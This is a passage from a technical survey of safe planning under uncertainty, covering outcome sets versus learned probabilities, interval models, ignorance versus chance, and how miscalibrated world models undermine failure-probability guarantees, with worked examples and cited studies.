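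SAM+ also assumes that an action's effects on different facts are independent. Without some such restriction, each action could have a separate distribution over 2^|F| next states for each of 2^|F| current states, which is far too much to learn. But the assumption is often false. Suppose a file move works with probability 0.99 and otherwise changes nothing. Then "the file is on the new disk" becomes true with probability 0.99, and "the file is on the old disk" becomes false with probability 0.99. A model that treats these changes as independent gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 percent, that the file ends up on neither disk, though that never happens. This error makes the agent too cautious, but assuming independence can also make an agent overconfident, as it did for the skier with two roads and one blizzard.

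Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop this assumption and suppose instead that each action has a small number of possible effect sets, each of which may change any number of facts together. The file move has two, "on the new disk and off the old one" and "no change". This is close to assuming that each action has a small outcome set, though the learner still has to find out what the set contains.

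The algorithm in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* needs polynomial time and a polynomial number of samples when a constant limits the number of effect sets, but both requirements could still rise steeply as that number grows. It permits actions only in states where the learned model is accurate. It also guarantees approximate completeness, meaning that if the example runs reach goals of a certain kind, the learned model will, with high probability, contain plans that reach such goals. How widely the assumption holds is less certain. Deng and Juba (2023) wrote in a workshop version of the paper that it covers the benchmark domains of stochastic planning, but the later version claims only "many" of them.

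### Failure-free miles

For rare disasters, a safety case may need only an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

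By the 3/n rule, the required distance is 3 divided by the death rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the rate takes many more miles than bounding it. Estimating it to within 20 percent, again with 95 percent confidence, takes 8.8 billion miles, which is 1.96²/0.2², or about 96, divided by the rate. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Both figures assume a constant death rate per mile.

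The 275 million miles would support a probabilistic guarantee, but a worst-case planner would still have to keep "fatal crash" in its outcome set.

### The two costs compared

The table gives the number of independent trials of one action with five outcomes, at 99 percent confidence.

| What the learner wants | Trials | Trials if the tolerance is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| A bound of 0.001 on an event that never occurs in the trials | 4,600 | 10 times as many |
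| Every outcome, if none is rarer than 0.001 | 6,200 | 10 times as many |
| Outcomes covering all but 0.001 of the probability | 8,100 | 10 times as many |
| A probability of 0.001, to within 0.0001 | 660,000 (normal approximation) or 265 million (Hoeffding) | 100 times as many |
| The whole distribution, to within 0.001 in total variation | 4 million | 100 times as many |
| Every outcome, with no minimum probability | no number is enough | – |

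If the learner can trust a p_min, learning outcome sets takes far fewer trials than learning probabilities. The file plan uses five outcome sets, and with a p_min of 0.001 the agent can learn all of them in about 39,000 trials. The agent could instead use the Hη bound to show that a four-step plan fails at most once in 1,000 runs, but then each distribution must be within 0.00025 of the truth, even if the model's predicted chance of failure is near zero. That takes about 77 million trials per distribution, or nearly 390 million in total. Better intervals would reduce that number considerably, but probably not to 39,000.

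Without a p_min, the learner of probabilities has the advantage, because data alone can never certify that a set of outcomes is complete. This learner can still bound the combined probability of all unlisted outcomes and count them as failures. If 4,600 trials produce no unlisted outcome, then with 99 percent confidence, unlisted outcomes add at most 0.001 × H to the probability of failure over H steps. More trials can make that term as small as the guarantee requires for any fixed H, but no finite number of trials is enough if the job has no fixed end.

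## Where ignorance and chance enter each guarantee

Trials take time and can do damage, so an agent usually has to plan before it has learned everything about its actions. Its model then has to represent both chance and the agent's ignorance. An outcome set and a distribution combine the two differently, and each leads to a different kind of error.

Suppose the agent has several candidate models of an action and can't yet exclude any of them. For the outcome set to be complete whichever candidate is right, it has to contain every outcome to which at least one candidate gives a probability above zero. The set is therefore the union of the candidates' supports:

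F(s,a) = ⋃ supp P_M(·|s,a), taken over all candidate models M.

An agent might have three candidate models of a tool that sends files to a server. In the first, the tool always works. In the second, it never works, because the server expects a different format. In the third, it works half the time, because the network is unreliable. The union of the models' supports is {sent, not sent}. The agent would get the same set if it had ruled out the third model, leaving only the question of format, or the first two, leaving only chance. A planner that has only the set can't tell whether the outcome is uncertain because of chance or because the agent doesn't know which format the server expects.

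More data can exclude candidates and shrink the set, but only down to the support of the true model. If the format is right and the network never fails, the set can shrink to {sent}. If the network is unreliable, both outcomes stay in the set however long the agent observes it. (To exclude an outcome that might merely be rare, the agent still needs an assumed p_min.)

A strong plan works whichever outcome occurs, so it doesn't matter why the agent was unsure. But the planner may miss plans that are certain to work. Suppose the server accepts files at exactly one of two addresses, and the agent doesn't know which. Trying the first address and then the second is certain to succeed. However, taking the union gives each attempt the outcome set {accepted, rejected}, which omits the fact that if one address rejects the file, the other will accept it. The planner must therefore allow for two rejections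 and finds no strong plan.

The agent can preserve that fact by keeping the candidates separate. Badings and colleagues describe such a model, the multiple-environment decision process, as a finite set of models with the same states and actions but possibly different supports. In the server example, one environment accepts files at the first address and the other at the second. A plan that tries both addresses succeeds in each environment, although no strong plan exists when their outcome sets are combined into one model.

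### Five attempts

A single distribution merges ignorance with chance by averaging. Suppose a method for sending files either always works or never works, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. For a single attempt, the correct probability of success is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that only has to make a decision.

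Suppose the agent can try five times. A planner whose model contains only the number 0.5 treats the attempts as independent and calculates a success probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. The true figure is 50 percent, because if the first attempt fails, the other four will too.

Ordinary calibration tests may not reveal the problem. If someone tried many such methods once each, about half would work, as the model predicts. The model's predictions are wrong only after a method's first result, because that result settles whether the method works. The skier's model was wrong in the same way when one closed road was evidence of a blizzard, but here the common cause is a fact the agent doesn't know.

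Averaging can also make a plan look too dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a disk has a fault that destroys every file moved to it, and otherwise it is perfect. The averaged loss rate is 1 percent per move. For 1,000 files, a planner that assumes independence calculates that losing at least one is almost certain, when the true chance is 1 percent. But it estimates the chance of losing all 1,000 at 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, when the true chance is again 1 percent. The expected number of lost files is ten either way. The planner would therefore reject the job under a limit on the chance of any loss and accept it under a limit on the chance of losing everything, in both cases because its estimate is wrong.

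### Keeping the whole posterior

A Bayesian agent avoids these errors by keeping a probability for each candidate model and updating it after every observation to get a posterior probability. In the five-attempt example, one failure reduces the probability of "always works" from 0.5 to 0, so the agent predicts that every later attempt will fail too. Before the first attempt, it correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to at least one success in five attempts.

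Ignorance is usually less extreme than this. Suppose the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The first attempt again succeeds with probability 0.5, but after k failures in a row the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(k + 2). All five attempts therefore fail with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. The table shows the probability of at least one success under three assumptions, all of which give the first attempt a 0.5 probability of succeeding.

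| Attempts | Independent, each with probability 0.5 | Fixed success rate, all rates equally likely | Always works or never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.952 | 0.5 |

An agent can plan with a posterior by treating it as part of the state. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) describes this model, which is called a Bayes-adaptive decision process. The state "file not sent" becomes "file not sent, three failures so far", and each failure leads to a state with a lower chance of success. Ordinary value iteration over these larger states gives the right answer. It can also show that a quick test is worth running before a risky action, because the test changes the posterior.

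The larger states make planning much harder. If the agent has tried ten actions 100 times each, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible records of how often each one worked. The 50 percent chance of success also depends on the prior. If the agent gave "always works" a probability of one half only because it had no idea, the 50 percent figure is equally speculative.

Probability can still represent this kind of ignorance. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the view that one kind of probability, a rational degree of belief, describes both ignorance and chance. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If an agent's probabilities for an endless series of results don't depend on the order of the results, they are the same as if the process had a fixed but unknown success rate and the attempts were independent given that rate. The five attempts fit this description, with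 a rate of either 1 or 0, so a distribution over whole series of results handles the example correctly. The planner went wrong by reducing that distribution to one probability per attempt and multiplying those probabilities.

### When step-by-step planning still works

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that very few rules for handling ignorance can be applied one step at a time by value iteration without enlarging the state.

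They distinguish a model that nature draws once and keeps from one that it redraws at every step. In one of their examples, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues to the next step with an unknown probability X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If nature draws X only once, the expected total is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. A planner that averages over X at every step calculates 4/3, or about 1.333, which would be correct if nature drew a new X each time.

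The gap is small because discounting gives little weight to later steps. Without discounting, the expected total would be 2 if a new X were drawn at each step, but infinite if X were fixed, because values of X close to 1 keep the process going for a very long time.

The main theorem covers rules that reduce a plan's values under all the candidate models to a single number, such as the average, the worst case, or a percentile (for example, the value the plan reaches in 95 percent of the candidates). Benyamine and colleagues assume that this number depends only on how likely each value is, and that it never falls when every value stays the same or rises. If the true model is fixed, the only rules compatible with value iteration on the original states are the worst case and the best case. If the model is redrawn at each step, the average is also compatible.

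This theorem partly explains why so much planning research uses the worst case. Finding the plan with the best percentile, which seems a more moderate way to be cautious, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Finding the plan with the best average over a fixed set of candidates is also NP-hard. The theorem applies to discounted rewards and does not rule out methods that enlarge the state, as the Bayes-adaptive model does.

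### Solving an interval model

An interval model gives each outcome a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The width of an interval represents ignorance, and the probabilities inside it represent chance. To solve the model, a planner uses robust value iteration, which computes

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min_p Σ p(s') · Vₖ(s'),

where p ranges over all the distributions that fit the intervals for action a in state s. The agent picks the action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst distribution that the intervals allow.

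Badings and colleagues give an example with two outcomes. The probability of the first is in the interval [0.5, 0.8] and that of the second is in [0.2, 0.4]. Suppose the agent wants the first outcome. The planner can find the worst distribution in three steps:

1. Give each outcome its lower bound. The outcomes receive 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3.
2. Add as much of the remainder as possible to the outcome with the lowest value. The second outcome rises to its upper bound of 0.4, which leaves 0.1.
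3. Add what is left to the outcome with the next-lowest value, and so on until the total is 1. Here the first outcome rises to 0.6.

The worst-case probability of the first outcome is therefore 0.6. Its interval goes down to 0.5, but the second outcome would then need a probability of 0.5, which is above its upper bound. If the opponent were helpful instead, the first outcome would have a probability of 0.8.

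Now suppose the second outcome leaves the agent where it started, so it can try again. With one attempt, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.6. With two it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and with three it is 0.936.

If every interval has zero width, the opponent has no choice and the calculation is ordinary value iteration. If every interval is [0, 1], the opponent can put all the probability on the worst outcome. The formula becomes

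Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min Vₖ(s'), with the minimum over all s' in F(s,a).

The values start at 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, so they are always 0 or 1. A state changes from 0 to 1 exactly when some action leads only to states that already have the value 1. The backward search for a strong plan adds states by the same rule, so with these intervals robust value iteration is that search, and the interval model is just an outcome set.

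Plans that retry benefit greatly from a lower bound above zero on the probability of success. If each attempt succeeds with a probability in [0.01, 1], at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99996. If the interval is [0, 1], the guaranteed probability is zero, because the opponent can make every attempt fail. The lower bound serves the same purpose as the fairness assumption behind strong-cyclic plans and needs the same justification, but it also limits how long success is likely to take.

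Leaving an outcome out of the model in effect assigns it the probability interval [0, 0], so a modeller who uses intervals still needs a complete list of outcomes.

### Guarantees with two levels

Intervals estimated from samples may not contain the true probabilities. A guarantee based on them has the form "with confidence 1 − δ in the data, failure has probability at most ε", where δ limits the chance that sampling produced at least one wrong interval and ε is the highest failure probability the intervals allow.

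Suppose δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001. Before the agent collects any data, the chance that it will end up with a plan that fails on its first run is at most δ + ε, or 0.011, because the plan might always fail if an interval is wrong. Reporting only ε leaves out the larger part of this bound. δ is easier to reduce than ε, since the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The two numbers also correspond to different patterns of failure. If 1,000 robots use the same model, about one may fail by chance when the model is right, but all of them may fail when it is wrong, as all five attempts did.

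Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) combine a set, a distribution and a confidence level in one guarantee in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Their example is a drone that flies in random wind and has an unknown mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. They represent the mass by a set because they have no information about which values are likelier, and they represent the wind by a distribution estimated from samples.

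The method divides the possible positions and speeds into regions. For each sampled gust, it computes a box that contains every result the gust could have across the drone's possible masses. It then counts boxes to bound the probability that the drone ends up in a given region. The fraction of boxes entirely inside the region gives the lower bound, and the fraction that touch it at all gives the upper bound. If 600 of 1,000 boxes lie inside and 850 touch it, for example, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.85, with a margin on each side for sampling error. Sampling more gusts reduces the margin, but shrinking the boxes requires a more precise measurement of the drone's mass.

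With 480 regions and 480 actions there could be 230,400 intervals, and 99 percent confidence in all of them requires an error allowance of about two in a hundred million for each upper and lower bound. With 20,000 samples, this only about doubles the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound, from 0.011 for a single bound to 0.021.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a position within 12 time steps without exceeding a speed limit. They compared it with a baseline that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. A controller counted as safe from a given starting state if the drone's success rate was at least the probability guaranteed under the model. When the real mass was at either end of the range, the controllers that allowed for an unknown mass were safe from 100 percent of starting states, while the baseline was unsafe from 6 percent of them.

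"Unsafe" here means that the promised probability was too high, which is less serious than a crash but is what a guarantee is supposed to prevent. The experiment used almost no wind in order to isolate the effect of the unknown mass, so it reveals little about how the two uncertainties interact. It does show that a precise guess of the mass, in the middle of its range, can be good enough for most starting states and still invalidate the guarantee.

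In a second test, the same group controlled the temperature of a five-room building whose radiators had a power output known only to within 10 percent. With the finest division into regions, allowing for the unknown output increased the number of modelled transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the computing time from five minutes to eight. The group could in principle have modelled exactly how each room's temperature affects its neighbours, but a joint model of even two rooms ran out of memory. They therefore modelled each room separately and represented its neighbours' influence as a set of all effects consistent with a temperature difference of up to 5 degrees.

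### An opponent that chooses afresh

In an interval model, the opponent can choose a different distribution each time the agent acts. If the true probabilities are fixed, the model therefore allows variation that cannot occur in the real environment.

Suppose an agent can use method A, which works with probability q, and then method B, which works with probability 1 − q. The agent knows only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that both methods fail is (1 − q) × q, which is at most 0.25, so the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.75. An interval model gives each method the interval [0.2, 0.8] but omits the fact that the two probabilities sum to 1. The opponent can then give both methods a success probability of 0.2, and the guaranteed probability of success falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

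The drone's controller must handle the same kind of opponent, which can make the drone light when it accelerates and heavy when it brakes. The resulting guarantee still holds for a drone of constant mass, since it covers that case, but it may be much weaker than necessary.

The opponent's extra freedom makes no difference when the agent keeps retrying one action. The lowest success probability is worst for the agent every time, so an opponent that had to choose only once would choose it too. The freedom matters most when one unknown quantity affects several actions in different directions.

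Planners accept the extra caution because it makes the problem manageable. Badings and colleagues explain that planners can solve problems with simple goals in polynomial time when the sets of distributions are convex and the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently (rectangularity). The caution is also useful if the world does change, as when the drone picks up a parcel.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observes that robust planning may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases for the sake of a very unlikely one. He also points out that the usual robust objective protects against ignorance but not against bad luck, because it is based on a plan's average result under each model. This limitation matters for a plan that earns rewards, but less for a limit on failures, where the average is the failure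 probability itself.

How cautious the plan is depends on how wide the intervals are, and learning can narrow them. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen et al., 2022) describes an agent that plans against the worst case, using intervals it updates as it gathers data. The intervals were of two kinds, one with a stated confidence level and one that the agent adjusts by a simple linear rule. The paper reports that the resulting policies were conservative and that the predicted performance was a reliable guide to performance on the real process. The linear rule also worked well when the environment could change during learning. This matters because an interval computed from all past data on the assumption that nothing changes may become narrow around an outdated probability.

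### Is the distinction well defined?

The examples so far specified which uncertainty was ignorance and which was chance. In practice, the same uncertainty can be classified either way. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than by guessing, so the uncertainty would turn out to be ignorance. The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, and adds a third category for anything outside the analyst's frame, such as an outcome that nobody has listed.

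A planner doesn't need a fixed boundary between ignorance and chance. The chance of success in five attempts depends on whether the result of one attempt changes the probabilities for the next. It does for the method that always or never works, but not for the coin, unless the agent can measure the coin's motion. This is the question of whether nature draws the model once or at every step, and it has a definite answer within any model the planner might use.

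The dispute in machine learning is mostly about attempts to quantify each kind of uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) summarises the standard approach, which uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a result is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the candidates' averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of their separate predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. The method that always or never works has a total uncertainty of one bit. Each candidate gives one result a probability of 1, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A fair coin also has a total of one bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

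In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that this scheme fails because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty", for example, may mean the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These quantities can differ. With limited data, the entropy formula only estimates the last of them, and the estimate can be very inaccurate.

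Their alternative starts from a decision and the loss each possible mistake would cause. Uncertainty is the loss the agent expects when it takes the action it considers best, and the reducible part is the amount by which it expects new data to lower that loss. Suppose an agent has to predict whether the next attempt will work and loses 1 if it is wrong. Its expected loss is 0.5 both for the coin and for the method that always or never works. After one trial, the expected loss is still 0.5 for the coin but zero for the method. This seems a better basis for planning than a universal measure, because the agent can use it to judge whether a test is worth running before a particular decision.

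*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In its central example, an unknown bit determines the result in one situation, but all the training data come from another situation, where the results are fair coin flips. The learner learns nothing about the bit, however much of this data it collects. By the entropy measure, the uncertainty about the first situation is entirely epistemic, yet it never shrinks with this data, though a single observation from the first situation would remove it. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance that only a different source of data can remove. An agent's ignorance of the drone's mass is of the second kind if the agent keeps sampling wind and never weighs the drone.

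Young's results on ensembles are more worrying for learned world models. An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and engineers often treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. Young proves that under one kind of training, the disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under another, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting settings. In an experiment, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same. An agent that relied on disagreement would have become confident without learning anything relevant.

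According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), Sale and colleagues argue that the distinction is sound and that the trouble comes from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. The distinction also has some experimental support. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic measure tracked a text classifier's errors. The aleatoric measure tracked disagreement among the people who labelled the texts, with a correlation of 0.78 on one dataset. So the two measures can track different things in a system designed to separate them. But *Structural Limits* reports that studies have found the standard entropy measures strongly correlated with each other, so a planner that relies on a learned model's measure of ignorance needs evidence that the measure works.

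## How miscalibrated models undermine probabilistic guarantees

A planner can calculate a failure probability without a slip and still get it badly wrong, because the calculation starts from the model's probabilities. The usual check on those is a calibration test, which compares them with observed frequencies. If p̂ is the model's forecast, the model passes when

Pr(failure | p̂ = p) = p for every p.

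This is calibration on average, because the test pools all cases with the same forecast, however different they are in other ways.

Suppose an agent moves files to disks, some of which are failing, and its model gives every move a 1 percent chance of losing the file.

| Disk | Share of moves | Modelled loss rate | True loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Failing | 2% | 1% | 50% |
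| All | 100% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose an agent's model gives every file move a 1 percent chance of losing the file. The model passes a calibration test if 1 percent of all moves lose a file. But if the agent plans to move ten files to a failing disk, it calculates a 9.6 percent chance of losing at least one, when the true chance is 99.9 percent.

Calibration within each kind of situation is a stricter requirement. It requires Pr(failure | p̂ = p, g) = p for every kind of situation g, so the model would have to predict 0 percent for healthy disks and 50 percent for failing ones. A guarantee about an agent's plan also depends on calibration on the actions the agent chooses:

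Pr(failure | p̂ = p, the agent chooses the action) = p.

A planner doesn't choose at random, so a model can be calibrated over all the available actions and still be far too optimistic about the ones the planner chooses.

*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a forecast can ignore the situation entirely and still pass a pooled test. One example is "climatology", which always gives the long-run frequencies. The paper therefore also measures how much more accurate a model is than climatology.

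Average calibration can be enough for an agent that bases its decisions only on the forecast and whose actions don't affect the outcome. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains that such an agent, if it maximises expected utility, can do no better than to treat calibrated forecasts as true. An agent that also read the disk's error log could do better. The result applies to outcomes such as a diagnosis, which stays the same whatever treatment the doctor picks, but not to those a planner changes through its actions.

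Calibration within many kinds of situation takes a lot of data. Multicalibration methods calibrate a model for many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider their data requirements impractical even for common problems, such as classification with a moderately large number of classes. Ten yes-or-no facts about a disk, which someone must first identify, define 1,024 kinds of situation. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 in any one kind takes about 4,600 failure-free runs, or about 4.7 million runs for all of them.

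### Choosing the plan with the best record

Suppose a planner has ten plans, each of which really fails 2 percent of the time, and tests each one 100 times. A given plan gets through its tests without a failure with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ = 0.76.

A planner that picks the plan with the best test record and reports its observed failure rate will therefore claim zero risk about three times in four. On average, it reports a failure rate of 0.25 percent, an eighth of the true rate. Each plan's observed rate is right on average, so the error comes entirely from picking the lowest one.

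James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. To see why it is general, let fᵢ be the true failure rate of plan i and f̂ᵢ an estimate that is right on average. The smallest estimate is never larger than f̂ᵢ, whichever plan i is, so its expected value is at most fᵢ for every plan. Therefore

E[minᵢ f̂ᵢ] ≤ minᵢ fᵢ,

and no plan the planner can pick has a true rate below the right-hand side. When the plans are equally good, the gap grows with the number of plans.

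A confidence bound is less reliable than it appears if the planner calculates it only for the plan that did best in testing. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that a plan fails at most 3 percent of the time. But if the planner tested ten plans that all failed slightly more than 3 percent of the time, the probability that at least one would have no failures in 100 runs is nearly 40 percent. The planner would then falsely claim that this plan met the 3 percent limit. It can restore the 95 percent confidence by dividing the allowed 5 percent chance of error among the ten plans. Each plan then needs about 177 runs without a failure instead of 100. With a million plans, each would need about 560.

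It is usually easier to pick a plan, then test it again and ignore the old record. The new runs had no influence on the choice, so they give an unbiased estimate of the plan's failure rate. A Bayesian planner can instead correct the estimate from the old record. Suppose its prior is centred on a failure rate of 2 percent and has the weight of 100 runs. After 100 runs without a failure, its estimate is 1 percent instead of zero. If the prior accurately describes the plans' failure rates, this estimate needs no further correction for selection, because it already accounts for the data that determined the choice.

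### Errors that attract the planner

The ten plans had noisy records. A learned model can also be consistently wrong about particular actions, and a planner that searches for the safest plan will tend to choose plans that the model wrongly rates as safe.

Suppose a robot can take any of 1,000 routes. Its model correctly gives 999 of them a failure probability of 1 percent, but gives the last one a probability of zero when it actually fails half the time. A tester who tries routes at random will hardly notice the error, because the average predicted failure rate is 1 percent and the true average is 1.05 percent. But the planner chooses the route with the lowest predicted risk, so it picks the bad route every time and the robot fails on half its runs. Simulating that route a million more times in the same model would not reveal the error, because the route never fails in the model.

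The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is that the top-ranked plan ranks first because of an error in the model. Planners often compare enough plans for this to matter. In an inventory-control experiment in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019), the planner generated 5,000 random sequences of orders for each decision and acted on the one with the highest predicted reward.

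### When a new policy changes the data

The agent's policy also determines which states it reaches. In the disk example, 2 percent of past moves went to failing disks. Suppose a new planner picks disks with plenty of free space, and these are often the failing ones because people have stopped using them. If half the files now go to failing disks, 25 percent of moves lose a file, even though each disk loses files at the same rate as before, and the model still predicts 1 percent.

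A model that predicted 0 percent for healthy disks and 50 percent for failing ones would still be calibrated after the change. A model that is calibrated within each kind of situation therefore stays calibrated when the mixture of those situations changes. But it may be miscalibrated if the new policy reaches a kind of disk that the training data didn't include.

Malik and colleagues prove that a model gives the correct average value for a policy if it is calibrated on the states and actions that policy visits in the long run. Checking this condition for a new policy therefore requires data from running it. Their method collects such data in rounds. In each round, the agent acts, records the results, retrains the model, recalibrates it on data held back from training, and plans again. This is reasonable for controlling a simulated robot or managing a shop's stock, but less so if an early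 failure would be a disaster.

The theorem also concerns an average over the states the policy visits, so it doesn't establish the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. In the earlier example of five attempts to send a file, the planner correctly estimated the chance that a single attempt would succeed but greatly overestimated the chance that at least one of the five would.

### What calibration tests have found

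Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested networks that classify images and documents. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, this error was 16.5 percent for a 110-layer network and 4.9 percent for a five-layer network of a 1998 design. The deeper network was more accurate but too confident. Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

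This error measure is a poor guide to rare disasters. If 1 percent of predictions have a gap of 100 percentage points and the rest have none, the expected calibration error is only 1 percent. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. This measure also pools the cases within each bin, so the disk model would still get a perfect score.

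Many recent world models generate video and don't report probabilities, so a tester has to estimate them by running the model repeatedly from the same starting image and counting the results. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues at the company Odyssey, 2026) did this with scenes whose odds are known, such as a die throw, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pegs. It tested six models on nine scenes, generating 32 videos for each model-scene pair. Of the 44 pairs with enough readable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated.

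The models usually produced too few of the possible outcomes. With Veo 3.1, the die landed on the same face every time, so the total variation distance from a fair die was 0.83. Good performance on one scene didn't carry over to others. HappyHorse sent a ball left and right equally often at a fork, but drew the same ball in every readable lottery video.

Tests this small can detect only large errors and provide little information about rare outcomes. A roulette ball should land on green once in 37 spins on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would produce no green in 32 videos about 42 percent of the time.

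The true probabilities of events on real roads are unknown, and each recorded moment has only one future, so Liu and colleagues test models by comparing ranks. They gave eleven video models up to two seconds of driving footage from each of 200 recordings and generated 16 continuations per recording. They then measured quantities such as the distance to the car in front. If a model's distribution is right, the real distance is like a seventeenth sample, equally likely to have any of the 17 ranks. It should therefore fall outside the range of the 16 generated samples in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8 percent.

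Across the quantities they measured, the real outcome lay outside the range in 28 percent of cases for the best model and 61 percent for the worst. In an example Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the failure, the car in front brakes in reality but in none of the 16 generated futures. Two of the models, Epona and DrivingWorld, tend to place the car in front too far ahead, which is dangerous because a planner may then brake too late. Three others tend to place it too close. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the best model had 1 billion parameters and did better than models with 16 and 22 billion.

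Calibration can be better on familiar data. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents video models for robot manipulation that estimate their own uncertainty, and finds those estimates well calibrated. The test videos came from the same dataset as the training videos, so the result doesn't show whether the estimates stay calibrated when a planner takes the robot somewhere new.

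### Predicted success and real failures

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, for example by making the robot release an object too early, and ran the altered sequences to find out which ones failed. In one set of simulated tasks, a released world model gave 79 percent of 484 failing sequences a success value above 0.5. The probability that it gave a random success a higher value than a random failure was 0.497, no better than chance.

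Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. If the data contain only one action for each starting situation, a model can fit them without learning how another action would change the result, but a planner has to compare the results of different actions. After the researchers retrained the model on verified failures, it gave only 30 percent of failing sequences a value above 0.5, and the ranking score rose to 0.743. The share of successful sequences that it wrongly marked as failures also rose, from about 31 to 38 percent.

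Lower optimism isn't enough by itself. In another set of tasks, the released model assigned a value above 0.5 to only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also assigned 0.5 or less to nearly all successes.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. They used latent world models, which predict a compressed summary of the scene instead of every pixel. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model using only camera images assigned a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the short action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

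Both studies look only at predictions that preceded failures, which doesn't test calibration. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 900 actions a 10 percent chance of failure and 100 actions a 50 percent chance. About 90 failures will come from the first group and 50 from the second, so about 64 percent of failures will follow a forecast of only 10 percent, even though every forecast was correct. Low predictions before real spills therefore don't prove miscalibration. The comparison with the touch sensor is stronger evidence of a fault, because it shows that the robot could have had the information it needed. Xu and colleagues don't assume that their success values are calibrated probabilities.

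In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, the robot had to lift a pan of wax before it overheated. A simple classifier trained on the camera model's internal state was right 87 percent of the time, but safe images were much more common than unsafe ones. When the researchers gave the two groups equal weight, accuracy was 63 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A controller using the camera model failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time.

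### What the remedies repair

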